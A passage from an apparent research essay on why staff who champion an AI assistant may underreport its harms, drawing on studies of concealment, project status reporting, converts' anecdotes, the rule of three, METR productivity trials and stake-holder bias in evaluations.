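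The loan officers' choice can be reduced to a rule, at the price of some simplification. A person reports bad news when

**cost of admitting it < chance of exposure × cost of being exposed**

If exposure is three times as bad for a person as admission, which is within the range the bank study suggests, that person reports only when the chance of exposure is above one third. If exposure is five times as bad, a chance above one fifth is enough. The rule leaves out conscience, loyalty and the hope that the problem will go away, and few people know their chance of exposure to within ten percentage points. It is useful mainly for showing which facts about a workplace matter.

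Suppose a clerk on the insurance manager's team notices that the assistant told a claimant she had sixty days to appeal when she had thirty. Only the team and the claimants read these letters, and this claimant doesn't know hers is wrong. If the insurer later rejects her appeal as late, she may assume she misread the letter, and if she complains, the complaint goes back to the same team.

If the chance of exposure is one in twenty, the manager's expected penalty for silence is 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, compared with 1 for admission. Threatening harsher punishment would do little, since the insurer would have to make the penalty for exposure more than twenty times the penalty for admission before the manager had a selfish reason to speak. Having someone outside the team read a sample of the letters would work better, as would removing almost all of the penalty for admission.

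The loan officers were much more likely to be exposed than an AI champion is. A firm that stops paying its debts is hard to hide from a bank, and a successor was on the way. Many harmful AI errors leave no such trace, and a champion usually has no set date when someone else will take over the system and read its records. If champions care about their careers as much as the loan officers did, they should be more tempted to keep quiet about an incident that only their own team can see.

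### How credit adds to the cost

Wanting credit discourages people from admitting errors, as fear of blame does. Suppose the directors are about to promote the insurance manager for the assistant's success, and the promotion is worth another 1 to her. She now loses 2 if she admits the error and 4 if it is exposed, because she would miss the promotion either way. She reports only when the chance of exposure is above one half, where before it was one third. If she is promoted before anyone finds the error, and she keeps the promotion, she still loses only 3 from exposure and the threshold rises to two thirds.

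People also give credit for sticking with a project. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. In the first, participants read about an airline executive deciding whether to fund a version of the radar-proof plane from Arkes and Blumer's scenario. When the airline had already spent $10 million and the plane was nearly finished, participants rated an executive who continued the project 4.08 out of 5 for competence and one who stopped it 3.46. They also rated the executive who continued as warmer (3.66 to 3.28).

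When the airline had spent nothing, participants thought the executive who turned the plane down was more competent, so they were not simply rewarding boldness. Umphres found the same reversal in competence ratings for a governor with a nearly finished infrastructure project and for a hotel guest watching a dull film he had paid for.

In the last experiment, participants divided a 20-cent bonus between themselves and a decision maker they believed was another online worker. They gave 26% more to one who had persisted with the project than to one who had stopped, and 20% more in the replication, though the difference in cash was little more than a cent. The decision maker had taken over after the company made its first investment, so participants were rewarding loyalty to a project that somebody else had started. An official who inherits an automated system might earn the same approval for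 keeping it.

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that people also entrusted 29% more money to a partner who had persisted. They saw people who persisted as having more integrity and goodwill. But the difference in perceived ability was small and could have been due to chance, so Umphres's result for competence looks less secure.

If people persisted to win approval, they should persist more when others are watching. Dorison and colleagues tested this with 1,589 participants and found that being observed made no detectable difference. They suggest that people may already have absorbed what others think of quitters. It may also be that others do approve of persistence, but people don't persist to get that approval.

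None of these decision makers hid anything. The observers knew about the rival plane and still approved of persistence. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about reporting. They suggest that a champion loses approval when bad news leads her to abandon the system. If the insurance manager reports the deadline errors and asks for a month to fix them, she is still persisting with the assistant, so she may lose much less approval than if she recommends switching it off.

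### Silence in software projects

Deploying an AI system is more like a software project than a bank loan, and software researchers have studied silence about bad news for decades. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) drew on 14 studies that at least one of them had worked on, including interviews, surveys and laboratory experiments. In one study, they examined the records of 56 experienced project managers and found that the managers' reports were biased 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that at least 40% of all reports were too optimistic, and that some made projects look worse than they were.

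Staff were less likely to report a potential problem when they thought they were responsible for it than when someone else, such as a contractor, was responsible. They were also less likely to report it when they thought there was still time to fix it, which makes a problem less embarrassing to admit but also easier to keep quiet about.

People can be more open about bad news when they can blame somebody else. In a comparison between the United States and South Korea, Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans were not. Most AI champions have a supplier to blame. An American champion might readily report that the model's output includes made-up facts, but be slower to mention that she wrote the model's faulty instructions.

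A powerful champion can also discourage other people from reporting bad news. Project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project if a senior manager had conceived it and repeatedly championed it. They also admitted to shading their reports more when the executive in charge had more power over their careers. One interviewee called it "career suicide" to report that such a project was failing. The insurance manager could therefore write an honest safety evaluation that was still wrong because her clerks had softened what they told her.

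Two experiments found opposite results on whether a sense of duty reduces this reluctance. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested their account of the reluctance in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, and Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*. In both, people who thought bad news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it. In the original experiment, people who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, but in the replication they were more reluctant. A sense of duty may make people take the problem more seriously without making it easier to tell their boss.

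The possibility of harm to others may matter more. Keil and colleagues report that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to pass on bad news when a defective product could injure somebody. Champions may therefore be more candid about a claimant's lost appeal than about a late delivery, but this depends on their seeing the error as a harm to a person. In an error log, they may see only a wrong number in a letter.

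Even when staff speak up, managers may not listen, which researchers call the deaf effect. Keil and colleagues describe failed projects in which staff reported problems to people who had the power to stop the work but carried on regardless. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, had severe problems when it opened in October 2013. Outside consultants had warned clearly of trouble that March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about the warning in April. Some members of Congress say they were still hearing in September that the project was on track.

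Decision makers are more likely to ignore a warning from someone whose job does not include giving warnings, as an auditor's or risk manager's does. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) also links this "deaf effect" to an illusion of control and to a sense that the workplace is highly political. The clerk who notices a wrong deadline has no official role in safety, and the manager she tells has personal reasons to ignore the warning. After one such conversation, the clerk may decide that reporting the next problem isn't worth the trouble.

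### Careers that depend on using AI

How much people risk by admitting bad news about a project depends on what their employer rewards, and some employers, such as Carta, have begun to reward AI use itself. Cawley (2026) reported in December, in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, that bosses say AI has become an appraisal issue.

Several press reports from autumn 2026 describe workers giving false accounts of their AI use or skills. In *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses*, Hale (2026) reported that fear was leading workers to lie about adopting AI. A month later, in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, Hale reported that they were also lying about how much it had helped them. In *Faking it*, McEachran (2026) described research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills because they feared losing their jobs.

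*Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports contrary evidence. A survey by the software vendor WalkMe found in August that employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that they had gained unearned confidence. That is hardly better for safety, because a worker who knows she is bluffing may at least check the output before she sends it.

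This survey is weak evidence that people hide safety incidents. It relies on people admitting that they lie, and the vendor has an interest in the result. Exaggerating one's AI use is also less serious than concealing a harmful error. A better test would follow an employer that starts counting AI use in appraisals and compare the errors staff report, before and after the change, with the errors an outsider finds in the same records.

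Exaggerated claims of use can still spoil a safety evaluation. Suppose the insurer finds 10 wrong deadlines in 10,000 letters that its clerks say they wrote with the assistant. If the clerks wrote half of those letters by hand but claimed otherwise to please their manager, and the assistant produced all the wrong deadlines, its true error rate is twice the recorded rate. Claims about benefits can also discourage staff from reporting problems later. A clerk who wrote in her appraisal that the assistant saves her a day a week will find it awkward to report in March that she spends that day correcting its letters.

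### When fear produces candour

There is a serious argument for letting the champion judge safety. If a newspaper discovers that the assistant has caused hundreds of claimants to lose their appeals, the directors will remember who persuaded them to buy it. She has more to lose from a public failure than anyone else in the organization, so she has more reason to find the fault before a newspaper does.

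The argument is strongest before launch, when a fault is an ordinary test result and reporting it does her little harm. Reporting a fault is harder for her after she has vouched for the assistant to the whole company for six months. The rule also supports the argument up to a point, because a scandal could be so damaging that even a small chance of it outweighs an embarrassing meeting.

But fear of a scandal can also make people expect harsher punishment for admitting a fault. The manager may expect the directors to punish her just as hard for reporting the wrong deadlines as for being caught hiding them. Under the rule, she then does better to stay silent unless exposure is certain, and even then she gains nothing by speaking. Fear leads people to admit a fault when they think it will come out anyway and expect milder treatment for owning up. It leads them to hide the fault when they think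 it will stay hidden or that owning up won't help them. If they think they can repair it first, they are likely to wait.

More scrutiny does not always make people more candid. In *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) studied projects in which staff thought their auditors' questions were unfair and added nothing, and responded with defensive reports. The auditors took these reports as signs of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the staff more defensive.

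The Argentine bank and these auditors both threatened people with exposure, yet the loan officers became more accurate while the project staff became more evasive. Trust probably explains part of the difference. When Keil and colleagues surveyed project managers about a hypothetical failing project, trust in their supervisor most strongly influenced whether they would expose it. The loan officers also had less reason to feel accused, because the routine they faced applied to everyone.

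Who controls the evidence probably matters too. A new loan officer took over the whole relationship and could visit the firm to see for herself. The auditors depended on the project staff for much of their information, so the staff could respond to closer scrutiny by making problems harder to find. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, found that rotation has its own weakness where information is hard to verify. If the insurance manager decides which letters a reviewer sees, a stricter reviewer may get a more carefully chosen set.

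## What does a conversion from sceptic to enthusiast do to judgement?

In a conversion experience, a striking personal success with a tool turns a sceptic into an advocate. The loan officers and project managers stood to lose something by reporting bad news, but a convert may have no money or promotion at stake. She has seen the tool do something she thought it couldn't, and she may conclude more from that than she should.

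None of the studies closest to this subject had converts rate a system's safety, so any answer has to rest on converts' own accounts, the arithmetic of rare events, and experiments on related questions.

### Four converts

Joris Janssen helps run Luscii, a company whose software lets nurses monitor patients at home. In January 2026, he asked Claude Code to rebuild a slow internal tool that had annoyed him for years. Within two hours, while he was busy with meetings and email, he had a working version. A month earlier, in *AI Agents at Work*, Kaptein and Janssen (2025) had predicted that AI agents would take a few more years to produce this kind of result.

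Luscii's *The engineers who didn’t show up during AI week* describes how he next let every engineer pause normal work for a week to experiment with AI. Only twelve took part, fewer than half, and they were already enthusiasts. The sceptics had warned that AI tools could introduce hard-to-solve bugs, which are dangerous in health care. He admits he had "mostly dismissed" such worries.

Steven De Coeyer, who writes on the software company Silverfin's engineering blog, had tried several AI coding tools and thought they were over-hyped. Then he read a post in which another developer, Fatih Arslan, admitted he had been wrong about AI coding. De Coeyer tried Claude Code, and it worked for him. In his post *Rewriting My Workflow*, he encourages the remaining sceptics to try it for a week on one annoying task. He also asks whether teams still need the same approval gates if an agent can write, test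 and deploy code by itself.

In *From AI Skeptic to Practitioner*, a third convert, who signs only with an online handle, describes sharing screenshots of AI failures and laughing at them. They also had practical objections: their employer had no rules about AI, and they didn't trust the tools with real data. Then they took a four-hour training course and tried the tool on a problem from their own job, and it worked. "The skepticism didn't stand a chance against actual results," they write. They don't mention the missing rules or the data again, although solving a work problem doesn't show where the data went.

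Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, changed his mind more slowly. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) recalls that he was a heavy sceptic when he gave Google's Gemini a screenshot of another program's menu and asked it to recreate the menu. It did so well that he ships a lightly modified version in his own software. But other tasks went badly, and Claude Code didn't impress him at first either. He then forced himself to do his work twice, first by hand and then by getting the agent to match the result. He eventually decided he couldn't go back, though he says he isn't trying to convince anyone else.

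Each success showed that the tool could do useful work, but didn't address the sceptics' worries about harm. Janssen's AI week could not have addressed them, because projects had to be safe and leave the company's core platform alone. That rule was sensible, but it meant that the twelve working demonstrations gave no evidence of how AI-written code would behave in the software nurses depend on.

These four people chose to publish their stories, and people who tried a tool and had no strong reaction probably write fewer posts. So the accounts show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

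### What five hundred good results can prove

One success can be good evidence that a tool is useful, because the user can discard the failures. Safety depends on how often something goes wrong across everyone's uses, including those a convert never sees, so even hundreds of personal successes are weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Suppose the insurance manager has used the assistant for 500 letters and none of them has harmed a claimant. If each letter has the same chance *p* of doing harm, and one letter doesn't affect another, the chance of 500 harmless letters is (1 − *p*)^500. To find the highest harm rate that is compatible with her record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

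**(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use it when a trial has no cases of a particular side effect. For the insurer, a harm rate of 0.6% would mean 600 harmful letters in every 100,000.

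If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the manager has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no harm in 500 letters, even though the system harms 100 claimants in every 100,000 letters. She would need about 3,000 harmless letters to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence.

All this assumes that the manager would notice any harm. When a treatment is reported to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If she hears about only one in ten of the harmful letters, her 500 letters are compatible with a harm rate of up to 6%.

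The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of her letters dealt with appeals, the upper limit for appeal letters is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, even if she notices every harm.

Collecting the stories of many converts can make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 people each use a tool 500 times, and it does harm once in 1,000 uses. About 606 of them will see no harm. If only those 606 recommend the tool, their stories cover 303,000 uses without harm. Someone who applied the rule of three to that total would conclude that the harm rate was at most about 1 in 100,000, which is about a hundredth of the true rate.

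Still, 500 harmless letters are some evidence that the system is safe. If one letter in twenty did visible harm, the manager would almost certainly have seen a case. Her experience can rule out a disastrous system if the harm is visible, future letters resemble hers, and the supplier doesn't change the model.

### When people misjudge their own results

Users can also misjudge what they saw firsthand. The best-known evidence is about speed and comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. Speed should be easier to judge than safety because anyone can time a task.

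*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in early 2025.

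The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated a 20% cut. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers themselves reported how long each task took, and those times showed the slowdown, yet they misjudged the overall comparison. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to compare the work they did with AI to a guess about how it would have gone without it. A convert who says the assistant has reduced mistakes has to make the same kind of comparison.

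Conversion can't explain the error, though, because economists and machine learning experts who had read a description of the study were further off than the developers. AI increased the time by 19%, but the economists predicted a 39% cut and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. Experience improved the developers' judgement only slightly, from a predicted cut of 24% to an estimated cut of 20%.

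METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, did not find the slowdown again. It used newer tools and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that AI had cut task times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect (a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

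METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. A participant in the first trial describes doing this in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. It judged that developers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown is not a reliable estimate of the current effect.

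Developers do seem to have some idea of where AI helps. TFD's reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

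METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. This may be because they do different work, or because they knew about the 2025 trial and overcorrected. METR weakly favours a more encouraging explanation, that knowing the trial's results made their answers more accurate.

More recent data suggest that individual users may not notice problems that affect other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the software analytics vendor Faros AI. By May 2026, the gains for individuals had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These records can't prove that AI caused the incidents, and rare incidents can double in number and still be rare. But a convert could notice the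 time she saves without seeing that her colleagues have more code to review or that customers have lost service.

### Did they suffer for it, or commit to it?

Psychologists have also proposed that people overrate things they have suffered for. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited college students for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. They gave some students a difficult initiation, some an easy one and some none, then had them take part in a deliberately boring discussion. According to a textbook summary, 1cademy's *Aronson and Mills' Experiment on Justification of Effort*, students who had the difficult initiation rated the group significantly more favourably. A later experiment, *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), changed the design to try to rule out other explanations.

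Effort justification fits the four converts badly. Janssen needed two hours, and the anonymous convert took a four-hour course. Under this theory, Hashimoto, who describes doing his work twice as "excruciating", should have become the keenest advocate, but he was the most reserved. Four cases are too few to refute the theory, but effort is unlikely to explain a conversion that took an afternoon. It may matter more for a champion who has spent a year working to get good results from a difficult system.

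Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers a broader explanation. It holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict and try to relieve it, often by changing their attitude to match what they have done. In 1956, Jack Brehm reported that after people chose between two objects, they rated the chosen one higher and the other lower.

Chen and Risen's 2010 paper, *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, found a flaw in that method. Suppose someone slightly prefers a lamp to a kettle but happens to rate them equally. He picks the lamp, and when he rates the objects again, he rates the lamp higher, in line with his original preference. Choosing the lamp seems to have made him like it more, although his opinion never changed.

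Researchers then redesigned the experiment to remove this problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 of these redesigned studies, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. This strengthens the case that choosing something can make people think better of it, which the sunk-cost experiments left in doubt. But liking something more is different from underestimating how often it causes harm. A convert also usually likes the tool before she chooses it, so choosing it would deepen her enthusiasm rather than start it.

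Speaking up in public might commit the convert further. Psychologists usually study this by asking people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Dissonance theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. Two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing in favour of a policy they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to write. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

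Reminding students that they were free to refuse made no detectable difference. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 points among students who had heard the reminder and 0.97 among those who hadn't. Among students who wrote about the neutral topic, it rose by only 0.47. Writing the arguments therefore shifted opinions by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with writing the neutral essay, though the students still mostly opposed the policy.

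In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team responded to their critics. Some had objected that students in the "no choice" group still felt moderately free to refuse, which could have hidden the effect. The team replied that researchers had counted nine earlier studies as support for dissonance theory even though participants in that condition had reported feeling even freer. They agreed that they had not disproved the theory as a whole. But the original experiment had only ten people in each group, so its very large effect was never well established.

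For AI champions, the essay result matters more than the failed prediction, because arguing for the policy changed some students' minds. A manager who writes weekly posts about an assistant because her boss told her to may come to believe them about as much as a volunteer would. The students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, which would not require any dissonance. Because the researchers measured attitudes straight after the essay, the experiment does not show whether the change would last until a safety evaluation six months later.

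Dissonance theory also led to a popular belief that committed people become more fervent after a failure. The most famous source of this belief is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin. Martin predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the believers kept their faith after the date passed and began to seek converts.

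*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's account is false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the prophesied date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. Kelly adds that later researchers who observed other groups with failed prophecies generally did not find the predicted burst of fervour.

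There is little reason to expect a convert to defend an AI system more fiercely after an obvious disaster. The better-supported danger is that choosing a system and arguing for it will make the convert's opinion of it moderately more favourable.

### The case for trusting a convert

A convert changed her mind when she met evidence against her view, which is what people want from an evaluator. Somebody who has always loved or always hated AI can't say the same. The convert also remembers the sceptics' objections because she used to make them.

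A convert may know the tool's failures better than its critics do. Hashimoto learned by trial and error which tasks agents fail at. When he sees an agent make a mistake, he tries to prevent a repeat, often by adding a line to a file of instructions. In one of his projects, every line in that file came from an agent's mistake, so a critic who had never used the tool would struggle to write it.

Staying away from a tool doesn't make a person neutral either. Before converting, the anonymous convert treated every screenshot of a failure as a reason not to look further. Neither a collection of failures nor a collection of successes shows how often a tool fails. Some converts do want proper evidence. De Coeyer, for example, tells readers to time specific tasks before and after they adopt a tool rather than trust their impressions.

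These are good reasons to include converts in an evaluation, but the sceptics at Luscii show that people can be right about a risk without using the tool. After hearing about AI-related trouble at other companies, Janssen concluded that the sceptics had anticipated something he was ignoring. They knew without using Claude Code what a hidden bug could do to a patient with heart failure.

Janssen's second change of mind also shows that a convert can correct himself. He now reads all the AI-written code in his own projects and describes caution in health care as professionalism. But his own use of the tool had not gone wrong, and he still says he loves it. He reconsidered because of other people's problems and because a colleague's pressure to move faster made him see how he must look to the sceptics. A convert who hears only about her own results may never be prompted to reconsider.

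Converts are also unusually persuasive. Hours of talks about AI had not convinced De Coeyer, but he trusted Arslan because Arslan was not a corporate evangelist and had admitted to being wrong. De Coeyer then wrote his own conversion story. Because one convert can persuade another, an organization that hears from five converts may have fewer than five independent opinions. According to Anthropic's champion kit, a single successful experience resolves most concerns. If so, a good demonstration could win over the compliance officer without anyone having examined the risk she raised.

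### Which safety questions can a convert answer?

The insurance manager's experience is strong evidence on some parts of a safety evaluation and almost none on others.

| Question about the assistant | How far her experience helps |
|---|---|
| How does it usually fail, and what sets the failures off? | A great deal, since she has seen many failures and learned to avoid them |
| Can a user catch its common mistakes? | A fair amount, if the user is as practised as she is |
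| Which tasks should staff keep away from it? | A fair amount for obvious failures, but little for errors that look like good work |
| How often does it seriously harm a claimant? | Very little, because she has too few uses and doesn't hear about every harm |
| How will a hurried beginner get on with it? | Very little, because she now avoids a beginner's mistakes without thinking |
| Can the company remove a check? | Very little, because she got her good results with the check in place |

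Her confidence could do the most damage in a decision to remove a check. De Coeyer questioned the need for approval gates, arguing in part that developers already review code while the AI writes it. That may be true of a developer as attentive as he is, but his success came from both the tool and his attention, so it can't show how well the tool would work for someone less attentive.

The insurance manager's perfect record has the same weakness. If she corrected a wrong deadline in a draft before posting the letter, that letter counts as one of her 500 harmless uses, even though a busier clerk might have sent it with the error.

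## How much more favourable are evaluations by people with a stake?

The insurance manager's 500 harmless letters would be stronger evidence if someone else had checked them. The ideal way to measure how a stake affects a verdict is to have someone with a stake and someone without one evaluate the same thing. Researchers have come fairly close to this with aid projects, school programmes, drugs and psychotherapy, and in 2026 with a medical AI tool. Nearly all of these comparisons concern whether something works, and very few concern whether it does harm.

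### Who ordered the report at the United Nations

In *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner compared 1,082 evaluation reports that nine UN bodies, including UNICEF and the World Health Organization, published between 2012 and 2020. Some reports came from a body's central evaluation unit. Operating units, such as country offices, commissioned the others as evaluations of their own work, so these units were in roughly the same position as the insurance manager.

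Outside experts usually do the research in both cases, but the commissioning unit manages the process and comments on the plan and the draft. An operating unit that wants a favourable report can therefore push for one without writing it.

Few of these reports end in a grade, so the researchers measured their tone. They used a language model to classify almost a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A sentence calling a management structure efficient counted as positive, and one about a failure to address operational issues counted as negative. The model classified 89% of sentences correctly. The researchers then calculated the share of non-neutral sentences that were positive.

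Executive summaries typically contain about 60 sentences of praise or criticism. The predicted share of these that were positive was 58% (about 35 sentences) for reports that operating units had commissioned and 49% (about 29) for reports from central units, after adjusting for the year and for differences between the nine bodies. The gap shrank to about 5 percentage points in another analysis, which adjusted for each body's performance, autonomy and size and for the type of activity. That analysis also no longer compared reports only within the same body, so it's hard to say which change narrowed the gap.

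The gap was also about 5 points in the main text of the reports, roughly half the gap in the summaries. This may be because good news is more likely than bad news to be included in the summary. If so, busy directors, who often read only the summary, would get the most flattering version.

Eckhard and colleagues had also expected reports to be more favourable where senior management, rather than the member states, controlled the evaluation system's budget, staff and agenda, but they found no reliable difference. An evaluation unit can apparently depend on management for funding and still be tougher than the people who ran the project. But there were only three organizations in each group (management control, member-state control and a mixture), so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is better evidence for separating evaluators from the team they evaluate than for any view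 about who should pay them.

Tone is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy. Nobody knows how well the projects went, so the central units may have been too harsh. The two kinds of unit may also have evaluated different things. Operating units commission evaluations more or less as needed, or because a donor asks, and they could pick projects they know went well. The researchers controlled for whether a report covered a single project or something broader, but not for how units chose which projects to evaluate. The measure also gives every sentence the same weight, so a warning that a programme had endangered people would count no more than a complaint about late paperwork.

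Individual reports varied far more than the averages did, from about 5% positive to 100%. Who commissioned a report accounted, on its own, for only about 6.5% of the variation, so an insurer couldn't infer from one very favourable evaluation that its author had a stake.

### School programmes tested by their makers

Companies that sell teaching programmes often test them too, and American schools have reason to care about the results because some federal money is reserved for programmes with good evidence. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) uses the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's collection of research on such programmes. It counts a study as the developer's if the developer ran it or paid for it.

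On average, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme did. If independent researchers found that a reading programme raised test scores by 4 points, the developer's study would typically report about 7.

Comparing studies of the same programme rules out the possibility that developers who pay for research simply have better products, though it leaves fewer studies to compare. According to The Hechinger Report, which covered a 2019 draft, the researchers had 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies, but only 18 programmes had both kinds. The exact ratio is therefore less certain than the direction of the difference. The Clearinghouse had already selected these studies for quality, so checking that a study uses a respectable method evidently doesn't remove the gap.

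Unlike developers, AI champions often have no money at stake. Wolf thought money only partly explained developers' favourable evaluations, telling The Hechinger Report that "developers are proud of their products" and believe in them. The study can't separate the effects of pride and profit, so it doesn't show how much a champion with only pride at stake would exaggerate.

In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. This figure isn't comparable with Wolf's 1.7, because it measures how often results are favourable rather than how large they are. The review also compared findings on harms, the question closest to safety, but it had too little data to show whether sponsored studies were more or less reassuring than others.

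Psychotherapy research comes closer to measuring the effect of a stake that isn't financial. Psychologists call a researcher's belief in a particular therapy, often one they developed or trained in, "allegiance". In a 2013 overview of earlier meta-analyses, Thomas Munder and colleagues found a moderate correlation of about 0.26 between allegiance and favourable results, so allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. The correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs, since a researcher may believe in a therapy because it did well in earlier trials.

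### Why do the makers get better results?

A developer can get a better average without misreading any result. Suppose four trials of a reading programme find gains of 0, 2, 6 and 8 points, for an average of 4. If the developer doesn't publish the two worst trials, the average of the others is 7. This omission alone would produce a gap about as large as the one in the education research.

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold unfavourable results. Independent researchers are usually funded by a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the outcome, while a developer can decide not to release one. Wolf suggested to The Hechinger Report that a company might relabel a failed trial as a pilot and not publish it. Similarly, an organization could try an AI system in five departments and include only the three that were happy with it in the evaluation.

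If every trial were registered before its results came in, researchers could include them all and see how much of the gap remained. If it disappeared, missing results would be the explanation. The education researchers' professional society opened such a register in 2018, too late for most of the studies in Wolf's comparison.

Developers can also choose a comparison that favours the programme. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, described a study that left out struggling pupils who hadn't finished the programme but kept the weak readers in the comparison group. The programme would have looked good even if pupils learned nothing from it. Wolf found a developer's study that dropped some pupils after they had been randomly assigned to the programme. Anyone with the original list of pupils can check for this by restoring the dropped pupils and rerunning the analysis.

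In a later article, Wolf used the same Clearinghouse to compare tests written by people with a potential stake in a programme with tests written by others. Effects were larger on average on the interested parties' tests. Fifty of the studies used both kinds of test in the same subject, so the two could be compared for pupils who had received the same teaching. Differences in study quality or in how well schools had carried out the programme didn't seem to explain the gap.

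The two kinds of test overlapped surprisingly little in what they measured. The developers' tests weren't necessarily rigged, since a programme that teaches fractions can reasonably be judged by a test on fractions, and a general mathematics exam might miss real progress. But a school that buys the programme to improve its exam results will be disappointed. Likewise, an assistant that scores well on tone and grammar may still give claimants the wrong deadline.

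#### Perhaps they just do it better

A more charitable explanation for the larger effects in trials run by a programme's inventors may be that the pupils, patients or offenders really did better. The inventors know how to run the programme, care about it, and are on hand when something goes wrong.

In 2005, Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan found that programmes to prevent reoffending had larger effects when the evaluators had helped to design them. They discussed a "cynical" explanation, that the evaluators' interests distort the results, and a "high-fidelity" one, that their involvement improves the programme. Manuel Eisner argued in 2009 that criminologists had been too quick to dismiss the cynical view and should test it.

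Most comparisons can't distinguish between the two, because the same people run the programme and measure it. The insurer could separate these roles by having the manager's team use the assistant in one office and an ordinary team use it in another. The manager and an outsider would then each check letters from both offices without knowing which office a letter came from.

| Errors found per 1,000 letters | Manager's office | Ordinary office |
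|---|---|---|
| The manager checks | 2 | 5 |
| The outsider checks | 4 | 10 |

In this invented example, both explanations are right. The manager's office makes 60% fewer errors whoever does the checking, so her team does use the assistant better. She also finds only half as many errors as the outsider in either office, though somebody would still have to look at the disputed letters in case the outsider was counting errors that weren't there. If the insurer had only her figure for her own office and the outsider's figure for the other, it would be comparing 2 errors with 10 and could not tell how much of the difference came from each cause.

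None of the research above crosses the two roles like this, so nobody knows how much of the 1.7 comes from better work and how much from more favourable measurement. Wolf's comparison of tests is the best evidence that implementation doesn't explain all of it.

Even if the charitable explanation is right, results in the champion's own office are a poor guide to results in other offices, for the same reason that a convert's good results are a poor guide to other people's.

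### The fight over OpenEvidence

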